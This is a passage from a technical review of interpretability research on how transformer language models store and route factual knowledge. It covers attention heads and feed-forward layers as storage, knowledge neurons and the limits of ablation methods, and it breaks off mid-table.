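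Changing the training can reduce the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary ones. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored zero, and a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

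### A theory of acquisition and extraction

In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) offer a mathematical explanation of how fine-tuning on some facts can make others available. Their model has one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. It first learns from short sentences that contain some irrelevant context, a subject, a relation phrase and an answer. Several phrases, such as "was born in" and "hails from", can express the same relation. The model then learns to answer questions that contain only the subject and a marker for the question format.

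In pre-training, the attention layer learns to ignore irrelevant context, and the feed-forward layer learns to respond to subjects and relation phrases. The questions contain no relation phrase, so at first the model lacks part of the input it needs to retrieve a fact. Fine-tuning makes the neurons that respond to relation phrases also respond to the format marker. The marker can then replace those phrases, even for facts that never appeared in the fine-tuning questions.

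This works only if the fine-tuning facts cover enough of the phrases. Let R be the number of possible phrases, K the number that the model saw with each common fact, and N the number of fine-tuning questions. If N is large enough relative to R, Xu and Chen prove that

error rate on other facts ≤ R exp(−NK²/(2R²))

With 20 phrases and 1,000 questions, the bound on the error rate is 5.7 for K = 1, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound falls to 0.13 for K = 2 and to 0.0003 for K = 3. When NK/R is below a certain constant, they prove that the error rate stays above a fixed level, even though the model learned the facts in pre-training.

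The theory is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied wording helps, but the obstacle is different. Each sentence in the theory contains only one fact, so the model can't use a birth date or university as the address for another fact. Instead, the address lacks the relation phrase.

The proof assumes that all token embeddings are perpendicular, and it fixes the second feed-forward matrix in advance. In the key-value reading, that matrix holds the content, so we can't use the theory to determine which matrix stores facts in an ordinary model.

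Xu and Chen also trained GPT-2 on films and their directors. Its accuracy on new questions rose with the numbers of phrasings and fine-tuning questions, as the theory predicts. A test on Llama-3.2-1B gives weaker support. Fine-tuning on the capitals of places with many Wikipedia views gave 26.4% exact matches, compared with 20.9% for places with few views. Frequently viewed places probably appear in more varied text, but the experiment didn't measure that.

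### Separating the request from the fact

Researchers in these studies mostly infer the address by seeing which questions a model can answer. In *From Parameters to Answers*, a preprint from September 2026, Wei, Fang and colleagues tried to separate the address from the content within a single vector. Their main experiment used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 36 layers, and questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" They worked with the residual stream at the last position of the input, just before the model answers.

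They looked for two things in that vector: which country the question is about, and which continent is the answer. For a pair such as Kenya and China, the procedure at each layer goes like this:

1. Record the vectors for six other countries, two each from Africa, Asia and Europe, and average them by continent. The differences between these averages define a plane, and the part of any vector that lies in this plane counts as continent content.
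2. Subtract the vector for the China question from the vector for the Kenya question. Remove the part of the difference that lies in the content plane, as well as a direction that selects between two answers when the prompt supplies both.
3. Scale what remains to length 1. This is the request direction, r.
4. Ask both questions again in different words, and measure how far each new vector lies along r from the midpoint between them. If Kenya's vector is at +α, China's is at −α.
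5. Delete the request by subtracting αr from Kenya's vector, which moves it to the midpoint. Alternatively, reverse it by subtracting 2αr, which moves it to China's side. Then let the remaining layers run.

For example, suppose the vectors have three coordinates, the first two of which form the content plane. Kenya's vector is (6, 1, 5) and China's is (2, 2, 2), so their difference is (4, −1, 3). Subtracting its projection onto the plane, (4, −1, 0), leaves (0, 0, 3), which scales to the unit vector r = (0, 0, 1). The midpoint along r is 3.5 and α is 1.5. Deletion changes Kenya's vector to (6, 1, 3.5) and reversal changes it to (6, 1, 2), so neither affects the first two coordinates.

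A large enough change in any direction could disturb the answer. As controls, Wei and colleagues therefore made eight changes in random directions for each deletion and each reversal, matching its length. The controls for reversals were longer than those for deletions. For each deletion or reversal, they averaged the damage over all questions and subtracted the average damage caused by the most harmful of its eight controls.

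They measured damage by the answer margin, which is the log probability of the right continent minus that of the other country's continent. For names with more than one token, they averaged the log probability over the tokens. They used a small set of countries to choose layer 32 for the intervention and layer 36 for measuring its effect on content, then tested 24 new pairs with 96 questions. Before any intervention, the model gave the right continent the higher log probability on all 96.

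| Change at layer 32 | Margin lost beyond controls (95% interval) | Answers switched | Content at layer 36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete request | 2.418 (1.721 to 2.976) | 0 of 96 | no confirmed effect |
| Reverse request | 7.200 (5.422 to 8.634) | 15 of 96 | moves towards the other continent |
| Replace whole vector | not measured | 96 of 96 | not measured |

For single-token continent names, a loss of 2.418 divides the odds of the right continent against the wrong one by about 11, and a loss of 7.200 divides them by about 1,300. Most answers stayed correct even after the reversal because the right continent started with a larger lead.

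Reversal comes close to the substitution test for addressing. Wei and colleagues call the request "parameter routing", but it fits the definition of addressing better because it picks out a stored fact. The prompt about Kenya mentions neither China nor Asia, and the reversal adds almost nothing to the content plane. If the content at layer 36 moves towards Asia, the layers in between must have produced that change.

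However, the request direction may contain some content. The plane comes from only six countries and can't capture everything the model represents about continents. Both countries in a pair are always on different continents, so any continent information outside the plane would end up in the request direction, and later layers could convert it into the form measured at layer 36. If the direction is an address for the country, reversing it should also change the model's answer from Kenya's capital to China's. Wei and colleagues didn't try the reversal with a second relation.

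Timing may explain why so few answers switched. At layer 28, the content already favoured the right continent on 96.9% of questions, and reversing the request at layer 32 leaves that content in place for the model to use. Replacing the whole vector changes both the request and the content, so its perfect score doesn't show how much the request contributes.

Deleting the request tests whether the model needs it, but the evidence is incomplete. The estimated effect on content at layer 36 was positive, but its interval included zero, even after the researchers added eight more random controls. They later reanalyzed the same data and found an effect when the request was deleted at layers 28 to 31. That result is exploratory because they looked at many layers after seeing the data.

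### A shift from request to content

The request and the content also affected the answer at different depths. In Qwen, the request direction distinguished the two countries correctly at every layer, but deleting or reversing it detectably affected the answer only from layer 28. Its size relative to the whole vector began to rise steadily at layer 21, where the content favoured the right continent on 69.8% of questions. Deleting the content began to harm the answer at layer 27. The model therefore seems to form the content gradually while the request gains influence, with no sharp boundary between addressing a fact and representing its content.

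Wei and colleagues propose that the answer depends less on the request once the content has formed. They tested this in Qwen, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B with prompts that list two countries and ask for the continent of the first or the second. They used one request direction for all pairs, the average difference between asking for the first country and asking for the second. In tests on 24 pairs of new countries, deleting this direction did less damage in a fixed set of later layers than in earlier ones in all three models, while deleting the content still did considerable damage.

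The result depends heavily on how they define the request. When they built a separate direction for each pair in Qwen, deleting it in layers 32 to 36 still reduced the margin by 3.05 more than the strongest control. Deleting the shared direction in the same layers did less harm than that control. The pair-specific deletions were also about five times as large, so either their direction or their size could explain the difference. The shift was therefore shown only for one measured direction, and late layers may still use other information about the request.

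It also differs between models. Llama showed no sustained range of layers in which the request affected the answer, and the early effect it did show depended on which countries the researchers used to find the direction.

The content seems to be more than a preference for one particular word. Wei and colleagues found the change that moves "Africa" towards "Asia" and applied it to questions that required an adjective. In all three models, it moved the answer from "African" towards "Asian". They then told the models to use made-up codes, such as "dax" for Africa. The same change worked for only one of the 11 sets of codes that the models could already use correctly. The content they measured may therefore be partly tied to familiar words for a continent, which would make it closer to readout than a general representation of the fact.

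Another experiment tested whether two retrieved facts can be available at once, using the base (not instruction-tuned) version of Qwen2.5-3B. The prompt named two countries, such as France and Germany, and asked for the capital of one. The researchers changed the part of the vector that selects a country at layer 26, then ran the model twice from that same altered state, restoring the selection of a different country each time a few layers later. At the best layer, each run gave the matching capital and all the controls were passed on 28 of 40 questions in one group and 34 of 44 in another. For those questions, both capitals were apparently already in the activations, so the choice between them was routing. None of the three instruction-tuned models passed this test.

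## Components that both carry information and hold it

A component can have several roles at once, so researchers can't tell its roles from its type alone. An attention head routes information, for example, but its value and output matrices are trained weights that could also encode facts. Recent papers often describe transformers roughly as if attention heads only routed information and feed-forward layers only stored it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives as background that attention routes information across tokens and that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls attention heads "sophisticated routers".

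### A head that turns "France" into "Paris"

When a head at "is" attends to "France", it multiplies the vector there by its value and output matrices. Call their product W. In a copying head, W passes the vector on more or less unchanged, so "France" goes in and "France" comes out. But W can also be an outer-product memory. Let f and j be the vectors for France and Japan, perpendicular and of length 1, and let p and t be vectors that raise the scores of "Paris" and "Tokyo". The head could then have

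W = pfᵀ + tjᵀ

If the head puts an attention weight of 0.9 on "France", and W maps the other vectors in the prompt to zero, the head adds 0.9p to the residual stream at "is". It has moved information between positions and also supplied the capital.

This head behaves like a router, because blocking its attention to "France" removes its contribution to the answer. It also passes the test for storage. If l is the vector for Lima, replacing W with W + (l − p)fᵀ changes the head's output for France to "Lima" but leaves its output for Japan as "Tokyo".

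An experimenter could add a fact to a copying head in the same way, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the head held a fact beforehand. A copying head's trained weights only have to specify one rule, which applies to every token, including names the head has never received. The weights of a head that maps countries to capitals have to specify a separate entry for each country, unless the embeddings are arranged so that a single rule works for all of them, in which case the embeddings hold part of each fact.

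*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer with no feed-forward layer can recall facts using one attention head per relation. Another version needs only two heads per layer and has 1 + log R layers, where R is the number of relations. In that version, the subject's vector already contains a region for answers, so the heads seem mainly to select among facts that the embeddings supply. Both designs are mathematical constructions, and training might produce something quite different.

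### How much a head could hold

Each head in GPT-2 small has four matrices of 768 × 64 numbers, or 196,608 parameters in total. At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, a head could hold about 393,000 bits, enough for roughly 39,000 facts with 1,000 possible values each. The value and output matrices alone could hold half as many. A list of 200 countries and their capitals needs only 200 × log₂ 200, or about 1,500 bits, which is 0.4% of the head's estimated capacity.

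We can't rely on the exact figure, since the estimate is an average over whole models. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) gives some reason to think attention weights could store associations efficiently. It shows that a plain matrix and a feed-forward layer can each store a number of associations nearly proportional to their parameter count. However, its matrix is square and unrestricted, while the value-output product of a head in GPT-2 small can write in only 64 independent directions.

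Capacity therefore doesn't rule out storage in an attention head, but it suggests that feed-forward layers store more. Each feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million weights, twice as many as the 12 attention heads in the same block combined.

### Facts in the weights of trained heads

In their work on the three-step account of recall, Geva and colleagues also looked for facts in the heads' weights. They took every case where an attention layer's top token at the last position matched the model's answer. For each head, they built the kind of token-to-token table that Elhage and colleagues used to identify copying heads.

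For 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one attention head's table had the answer among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2, 150 heads contained such mappings, mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48. One head linked "iPod" to "Apple". Seven heads each produced the answer for at least 10% of prompts. Their strongest entries covered hundreds of associations, such as Korea with Seoul and Norwegian with Oslo.

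Some of these entries look more like guesses from a name than facts about a person. For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, one head linked "van" to "Amsterdam", and it would do the same for anyone else with "van" in their name. The percentages also leave out prompts where attention never ranked the answer first. Geva and colleagues read the mappings from the weights without changing them, so this part of their evidence is correlational.

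Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, developed this into a way to look for chosen relations in every head of a model. For the relation between countries and capitals, it works like this:

1. Build the same kind of table from the head's value-output matrix.
2. For each country, check whether its capital is among the head's top ten outputs (top 25 for Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary).
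3. Count the head as implementing the relation if it passes for at least 15% of the countries.

They applied it to 20 relations in six models. To test whether the heads mattered, they zeroed the highest-scoring ones in each model, up to 150 in Pythia 12B, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of random heads. They also measured performance on tasks that used other relations. The table gives accuracy for four of the relations in Pythia 12B.

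| Relation | Intact model | Random heads removed | Relation heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country to capital | 97% | 95% | 0% | 89%, then 90% |
| Country to language | 100% | 96% | 8% | 89% both times |
| Object to category | 78% | 68% | 39% | 90%, then 87% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 82% | 20% | 92%, then 63% |

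The results for capitals are striking because Elhelo and Geva chose the heads from their weights alone, before running the model on the task. But the results come from an ablation, which doesn't show whether the heads use their own mappings or carry capitals that feed-forward layers had already added to the vector at the country's position.

The method can't separate these two explanations because it uses the embedding of "England", whereas a head in a running model receives a vector that earlier layers have changed. In Llama-3.1 8B, a head's score for capitals correlated at 0.85 with how often it promoted the right capital after texts such as "This is a document about England". The correlation was below 0.5 for companies and their products. Changing only one country's entry in the value-output matrices and checking whether the model gives the new capital would be a better test, but neither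 study did this.

Of the heads that matched any relation, 38% in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B matched relations from several categories, such as knowledge and grammar. Between 20% and 36% of the matched heads had at least one mapping that lowered the score of the associated word instead of raising it.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) also analyzes attention heads from their weights, but focuses on a few that earlier work had linked to factual answers, including two in the smallest GPT-2. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits the value-output matrix into directions ordered by strength, and lists the tokens that best match each one. This describes one head in more detail, but a list of tokens can't show whether the model gets its answer from those weights.

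### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied what heads contribute while the model is running. They used 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, mainly with Pythia-2.8b. Because a head's output is a sum over positions, they could calculate how much of its effect on the answer's logit came from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's.

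Chughtai and colleagues classified a head as a subject head if it got more than ten times as much from the subject's tokens as from the relation's, and as a relation head if the ratio was reversed. They classified the rest as mixed. They acknowledge that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

- Subject heads deliver facts about the subject even when the prompt asks for something else. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised the score of "basketball".
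- Relation heads raise many possible answers of the requested type, such as tennis, golf and football for a sport, and the subject hardly affects which ones.
- Mixed heads do both. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", one head added 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" from the subject's tokens and another 0.30 from the relation's.

The contributions add together. Suppose a subject head adds 2 to the scores of "basketball", "Chicago" and "USA", while a relation head adds 2 to "basketball", "tennis" and "golf". Only "basketball" gets 4, although each head raised two other words just as much. Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward layers at the last position 30%. These shares exclude several components that lowered that logit.

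These results complicate the description of extraction as one head selecting the right fact from an enriched subject. Chughtai and colleagues found that subject heads read attributes from a vector that earlier layers had already enriched, so the results don't show that these heads store facts. A relation head is harder to classify. It can't store which sport Jordan plays, since its output barely depends on him, but its weights may store the link between the word "sport" and a list of sports.

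The importance of each type of head also depends on the question. Removing the relation heads' direct contribution to the logits raised the model's loss by 710% when it had to name the country of a landmark, but by only 11% when it had to name the main nutrient in a food. For subject heads, the increases were 250% and 191%.

### Feed-forward layers that gate, suppress or format

Feed-forward layers at the last position behaved much like relation heads in the same experiments. Whenever the prompt asked for a sport, they raised the scores of sports in general, but raised the right sport's score less than those of others. This makes an answer of the right type more likely without helping to choose between basketball and tennis. Chughtai and colleagues looked at only part of what these layers do, and only at the last position, so the same layers may still store facts about Jordan that they add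 when processing his name.

A feed-forward neuron can also act as a gate that activates only when two pieces of information are both present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* gives the example of combining "Golden Gate" with "Bridge" to represent the landmark. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, g + b − 1.5), where g and b are 1 if the input vector contains the first and second part of the name, respectively, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0.5 when both parts are present and 0 when either is missing. If the neuron's value vector encodes the bridge's location, the neuron both stores that fact and controls when the model uses it. If the value vector only marks the name as recognised, a later layer may use that mark as an address.

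The same mechanism can suppress information. For example, a neuron might have a key k of length 1 and a value vector of −k. If the residual stream has a component of 3 along k, the neuron's coefficient is 3 and it adds −3k, which cancels that component. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons that remove information in this way. Such a neuron needs to detect a direction, but can do so without storing any fact about what that direction represents.

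Feed-forward layers may also reinforce an answer that attention has already found. Geva and colleagues report that in 17.4% of the GPT-2 prompts for which a feed-forward layer ranked the answer first, an attention layer had already done so.

### Do "knowledge neurons" contain knowledge?

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a model holds a fact in a few feed-forward neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. They scored each neuron by gradually raising its activation from zero to its usual value and adding up the effect on the probability of the answer. They then looked for two to five neurons that scored highly across many prompts about the same fact.

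Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method to grammar. They tested BERT, an older model that fills gaps in text, on pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". For every noun paired with "these" or "those", the method identified the same neuron in one of BERT's upper layers. Setting this neuron to zero made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely and most singular ones more likely.

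It also made "scattered" less likely. That word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it appears more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects word co-occurrence more than a rule of grammar. The grammar neurons were about as concentrated as the fact neurons and were in the same upper layers.

Changing the neurons rarely changed the model's choice. On the grammar tests, accuracy fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues, who found that the method changed the answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

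Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, which edits feed-forward weights instead of activations. It succeeded on 99.79% of edits to countries' capitals in GPT-2 XL, but the changes were narrow. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still wrote that Rome is the capital of Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

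Garcia and colleagues take the opposite view of the same research, writing that studies that probe and edit models provide "strong empirical evidence" that feed-forward layers store facts.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "knowledge". Someone who knew that Rome had become the capital of Canada could also say which country has Rome as its capital. But a stored association can work in only one direction, as it does in the outer-product memory. Chughtai and colleagues similarly suggest that models store facts as one-way lookup tables. We would expect such a table to fail the reversal test, so failing it isn't evidence against storage in the sense used here. The grammar result isn't evidence against storage either, since the model also learned the link between "horses" and "those" and has to keep it in its weights.

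The weak effects are a more serious problem for Dai and colleagues' claim. If two to five neurons held a fact alone, silencing them should usually remove the answer. The low success rates suggest that other parts of the model also hold the fact, or that the method finds neurons that only influence how the model expresses it. The toothache example also shows that an edit can succeed for one wording without changing the model's answer for a close synonym.

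### Roles relative to a task and an intervention

One head in Pythia-6.9b carried information about individual athletes and may also have supplied a general list of sports itself, so a fixed label for it can mislead. Chughtai and colleagues found that the head raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the words for the relation. When they blocked attention from those words to the player's name, the head still raised the scores of various sports, but the same ones for every player. Earlier heads had evidently been moving information about the player to the relation's position, where this head picked it up.

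A claim about a component's role has to name the task and the intervention, because a head that stores a fact used in one prompt may copy names in another. For example, an experimenter can test the claim that rewriting a particular head's value-output matrices changes which capital the model gives for France. Calling that head "a storage head" is too vague because it leaves out both the task and the intervention.

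Attention tends to route information, and feed-forward layers tend to store it. Only attention can move information between positions. Feed-forward layers have more room for facts, and in GPT-2 they contribute more than attention does to enriching the subject's representation. But some attention heads contain mappings from countries to capitals, some feed-forward neurons affect only the form of an answer, and knockout results differ between model families.

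Researchers can design a model to keep carrying and storing information separate. Like the layer-replacement experiment, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) fixes the value and output matrices so that attention can only copy. Ordinary language models don't have this restriction, so researchers have to test the attention weights for stored facts too.

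## What ablation shows and what it leaves open

Much of the evidence about which components hold facts comes from ablation, and each ablation produces one number:

ablation effect = mean score with the component intact − mean score with its output replaced

A component's ablation effect is the drop in the model's mean score over a set of prompts when an experimenter replaces that component's output. The score can be accuracy, or the logit or log probability of the right answer. For example, if a model answers 90% of questions about capitals correctly, but only 35% after an experimenter replaces one attention head's output, the head's ablation effect is 55 percentage points.

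### What can make the effect large

Several different things could cause that loss of 55 points:

- Lost content. The head's own weights supplied the capitals.
- A cut path. The head carried the country's name, or a capital that another component had already looked up, to the position where the model needed it.
- A wrong address. The head helped to form the signal that picks out a stored fact, so a later layer now finds the wrong fact or none.
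- Unfamiliar input. The replacement gives later layers a combination of activations they never met in training, and they make errors unrelated to anything the head contributed.

The first three can produce exactly equal scores, as they did in the toy network. The fourth comes from the experiment itself. Li and Janson call the loss of information about the prompt "deletion" and the harm from misleading replacement values "spoofing". Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or leave the model with conflicting information that its training did not prepare it to handle.

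In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) report results suggesting that ablation can have substantial side effects on the components left in place. They zeroed the outputs of seven consecutive layers at a time and measured how far the log probability of the right answer fell. It fell by 9.588 when they zeroed the feed-forward layers, by 3.859 when they zeroed the attention layers, and by 8.437 when they zeroed both. If the drop measured how much useful content they had removed, zeroing both would lower the log probability at least as much as zeroing the feed-forward layers alone. With the feed-forward outputs missing, the remaining attention layers apparently made the right answer less likely.

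Ryu and colleagues call the window of feed-forward layers with the largest effect the "factual-salient layer span". It covers layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and layers 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B. Zeroing it greatly lowered the probability of names, numbers and answers but barely affected words such as "of". Such words are often easy to predict from their neighbours, so a model may need neither stored facts nor much routing to produce them. Unusually large effects were also more common for false statements than for true ones, which would be odd if the effect measured only the supply of stored facts. Ryu and colleagues use an unusually large effect as a warning sign to steer models away from false statements, and this use doesn't depend on which role the layers play.

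### How a real contribution can disappear

A component can also contribute to an answer even when ablating it has no measured effect. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit of "Paris", which is otherwise 0, and the best wrong answer has a logit of 2. With both heads, "Paris" leads 6 to 2. Removing either one leaves it ahead 3 to 2, so accuracy doesn't change, but removing both makes the answer wrong. Measuring the logit instead of accuracy would reveal each head's contribution here, but not if another part of the model made up for the loss.

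McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that other parts of a network often compensate when one part is ablated. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's chosen word. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is resample-ablated and later layers can respond.

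They expected the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. To find out why, they measured every later layer's direct effect before and after each ablation, and found two kinds of compensation:

- A later attention layer increased its contribution. After they ablated attention layer 18, for instance, layer 20 added more to the right answer than it had in the intact model.
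- Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading word, lowered it less.

In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer had added 2 to the logit of "baseball", ablating it would lower the final logit by only about 0.6. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. Almost all of the compensation there came from the feed-forward layers.

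If a second attention layer compensates for an ablated one, the model may have another copy of the fact or another route to it. A feed-forward layer can compensate even when the model has neither. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to a logit and a later feed-forward layer always cancels half of whatever it receives. The attention layer's net contribution is 1.5, so ablating it lowers the final logit by only half its direct effect, even though the model has no backup.

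Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate for missing components because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, and it still compensated, so dropout isn't necessary. They speculate that training sometimes breaks components, which would favor networks that still work without them, but they haven't tested this.

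Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour when ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up as a drop in the final logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between words. For some words it exceeded the original loss, so ablating the head raised the right word's logit.

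Perhaps 30% of this repair came from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the unembedding matrix reads it. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. Let r be the scaling factor after the ablation divided by the factor before it. If no later component responds and the replacement contributes nothing to the right word, then

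change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit − r × direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and r = 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has compensated for its removal.

Layers also counteract each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity between their contributions was about −0.2. At that value, the second of two equally long contributions cancels a fifth of the first. GPT-2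 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

A layer also reverses more when the previous layer contributes more. Ablating one layer therefore changes what the next one writes, so the measured effect reflects both layers. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit. If so, an ablation removes some features that the next layer would have removed anyway.

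Experimenters can look for hidden contributions by ablating several components together. This would reveal the contributions of the two heads in the "Paris" example, but it would also push the activations further from those that occurred in training. A large joint effect could therefore mean that the ablation removed every copy of a fact or that it disrupted the model more generally.

### Which value to put in its place

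Li and Janson tried to minimize the spoofing. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that least damages the model's predictions on the task. They start from the component's average output and improve the constant by gradient descent. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about any particular prompt.

Like optimal ablation, zero, mean and resample ablation insert values that don't depend on the current prompt, so all four methods delete the same information. Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation never does more damage than the other three, and they attribute any additional damage from those to spoofing.

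They compared the methods on the attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the optimal effect was this share of the effect measured by each standard method:

| Standard method | Optimal effect as a share of it |
| --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | 11.1% |
| Resample ablation | 17.7% |
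| Mean ablation | 33.0% |

By this estimate, about 89% of a typical zero-ablation effect on this task came from the zeros rather than the loss of information. The two methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared both with a more careful method, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with that method's results was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

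They then applied their method to factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They hid the subject by replacing its token embeddings with an optimal constant, restored the original output of a few layers, and measured how much of the answer's lost probability came back. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last position recovered 42.6%. In the usual version of this test, which hides the subject with random noise, restoring a window of five attention layers recovered at most 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. Using the constant showed more precisely where restoring attention helps, but not whether those attention layers stored the answer or delivered it.

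Optimal ablation can't distinguish the toy network's selector, table and bus either. No constant output is right for more than one of the four questions, so ablating any of the three leaves at most one correct answer.

The choice of replacement value can change which head appears most important. An informal 2026 experiment on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, studied a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. Zeroing head 3 reduced the feature's activation by 57%, the largest effect of any head, which suggested that this head drives the feature. But replacing head 3's output with its average (mean ablation) raised the activation by 7%. Under mean ablation, head 2 had the largest effect, an increase of 14%, although zeroing it had done almost nothing.

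The 57% may be an artefact of zero being an unfamiliar value. But head 3 could also drive the feature and still show no effect under mean ablation. The average came from 2,000 prompts that all contained a repeated token, so if head 3 sends the same signal whenever a repetition occurs, the average includes that signal and mean ablation leaves it in place. Using an average over ordinary text, where most tokens aren't repetitions, would help to separate these explanations. The experiment covered only one layer of one model and didn't include resample ablation, so its exact figures matter less than the disagreement between zero and mean ablation.

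### Bypassing attention in models that recite their training text

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) asked in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* which parts of a model let it repeat training text word for word. They tested six models from the GPT-Neo and Pythia families on passages the models could recite. For Pythia, they supplied 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the model produced the next 32 exactly.

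Zeroing an attention layer made the models write gibberish, so a gentler intervention replaced the layer's attention pattern with the identity matrix, which makes each position attend only to itself. The value and output matrices and the feed-forward layers still operate, but the attention layer no longer moves information between positions.

Menta and colleagues bypassed one layer at a time. Bypassing an early layer ruined the model's language as well as its recitation. Bypassing a layer in the last quarter of GPT-Neo-1.3B greatly reduced recitation but hardly changed scores on general benchmarks. The same pattern appeared in the other models, although it was weaker in the larger Pythia models. They conclude that deeper attention modules are "primarily responsible for memorization".

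Their case has several strengths. The intervention avoids the worst side effects of zeroing, the pattern holds across two model families, and the bypassed models still write fluent text. Their practical proposal, to bypass late attention so that a model reveals less private or copyrighted text, depends only on the behaviour changing. They also acknowledge that they didn't test feed-forward layers.

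That omission leaves the word "primarily" without a comparison to support it. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that reciting a passage requires late layers to move information between positions. To continue a passage exactly, a model has to identify it from many earlier tokens. If the feed-forward layers store the continuation, late attention may deliver the details needed to select it, and cutting this path would stop the recitation. If the attention layer's value and output matrices store it, the bypass leaves them in place but gives them input from the wrong position, which would also stop the recitation.

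Small errors also affect the two scores differently. If the model still gets each token right 98% of the time under the bypass, it reproduces all 32 tokens only about 52% of the time (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). The same slight disturbance may rarely change which of a few options the model prefers on a benchmark. Menta and colleagues also counted individual matching tokens, which is less strict, but the model continues from its own output, so one early mistake can make later tokens wrong too. Part of the apparent selectivity could therefore come from the scoring.

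A mathematical analysis supports the findings by giving upper limits on how far a bypass can change a layer's output. It suggests that changes in early layers can grow as they pass through later ones, which may explain why early bypasses do more harm. However, it does not identify which weights contain a memorized passage.

### Does Qwen store facts in early attention?

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* compares model families and bases a claim about storage on several interventions whose results don't fully agree. The researchers used 100 facts that each model could recall and ran three tests at the last token of the subject's name.

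The restoration test added noise to the subject's embeddings, which made the model lose the answer, then restored the clean output of one attention or feed-forward layer. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward layers helped most. In Qwen and in a DeepSeek model built from Qwen, restoring early attention also helped considerably.

The severing test started from a restored run, held one layer at its noisy output, and measured how much of the recovery disappeared. For each model, the researchers severed the attention layer and the feed-forward layer where the restoration effect was most concentrated:

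| Model | Recovery lost when severing feed-forward | Recovery lost when severing attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
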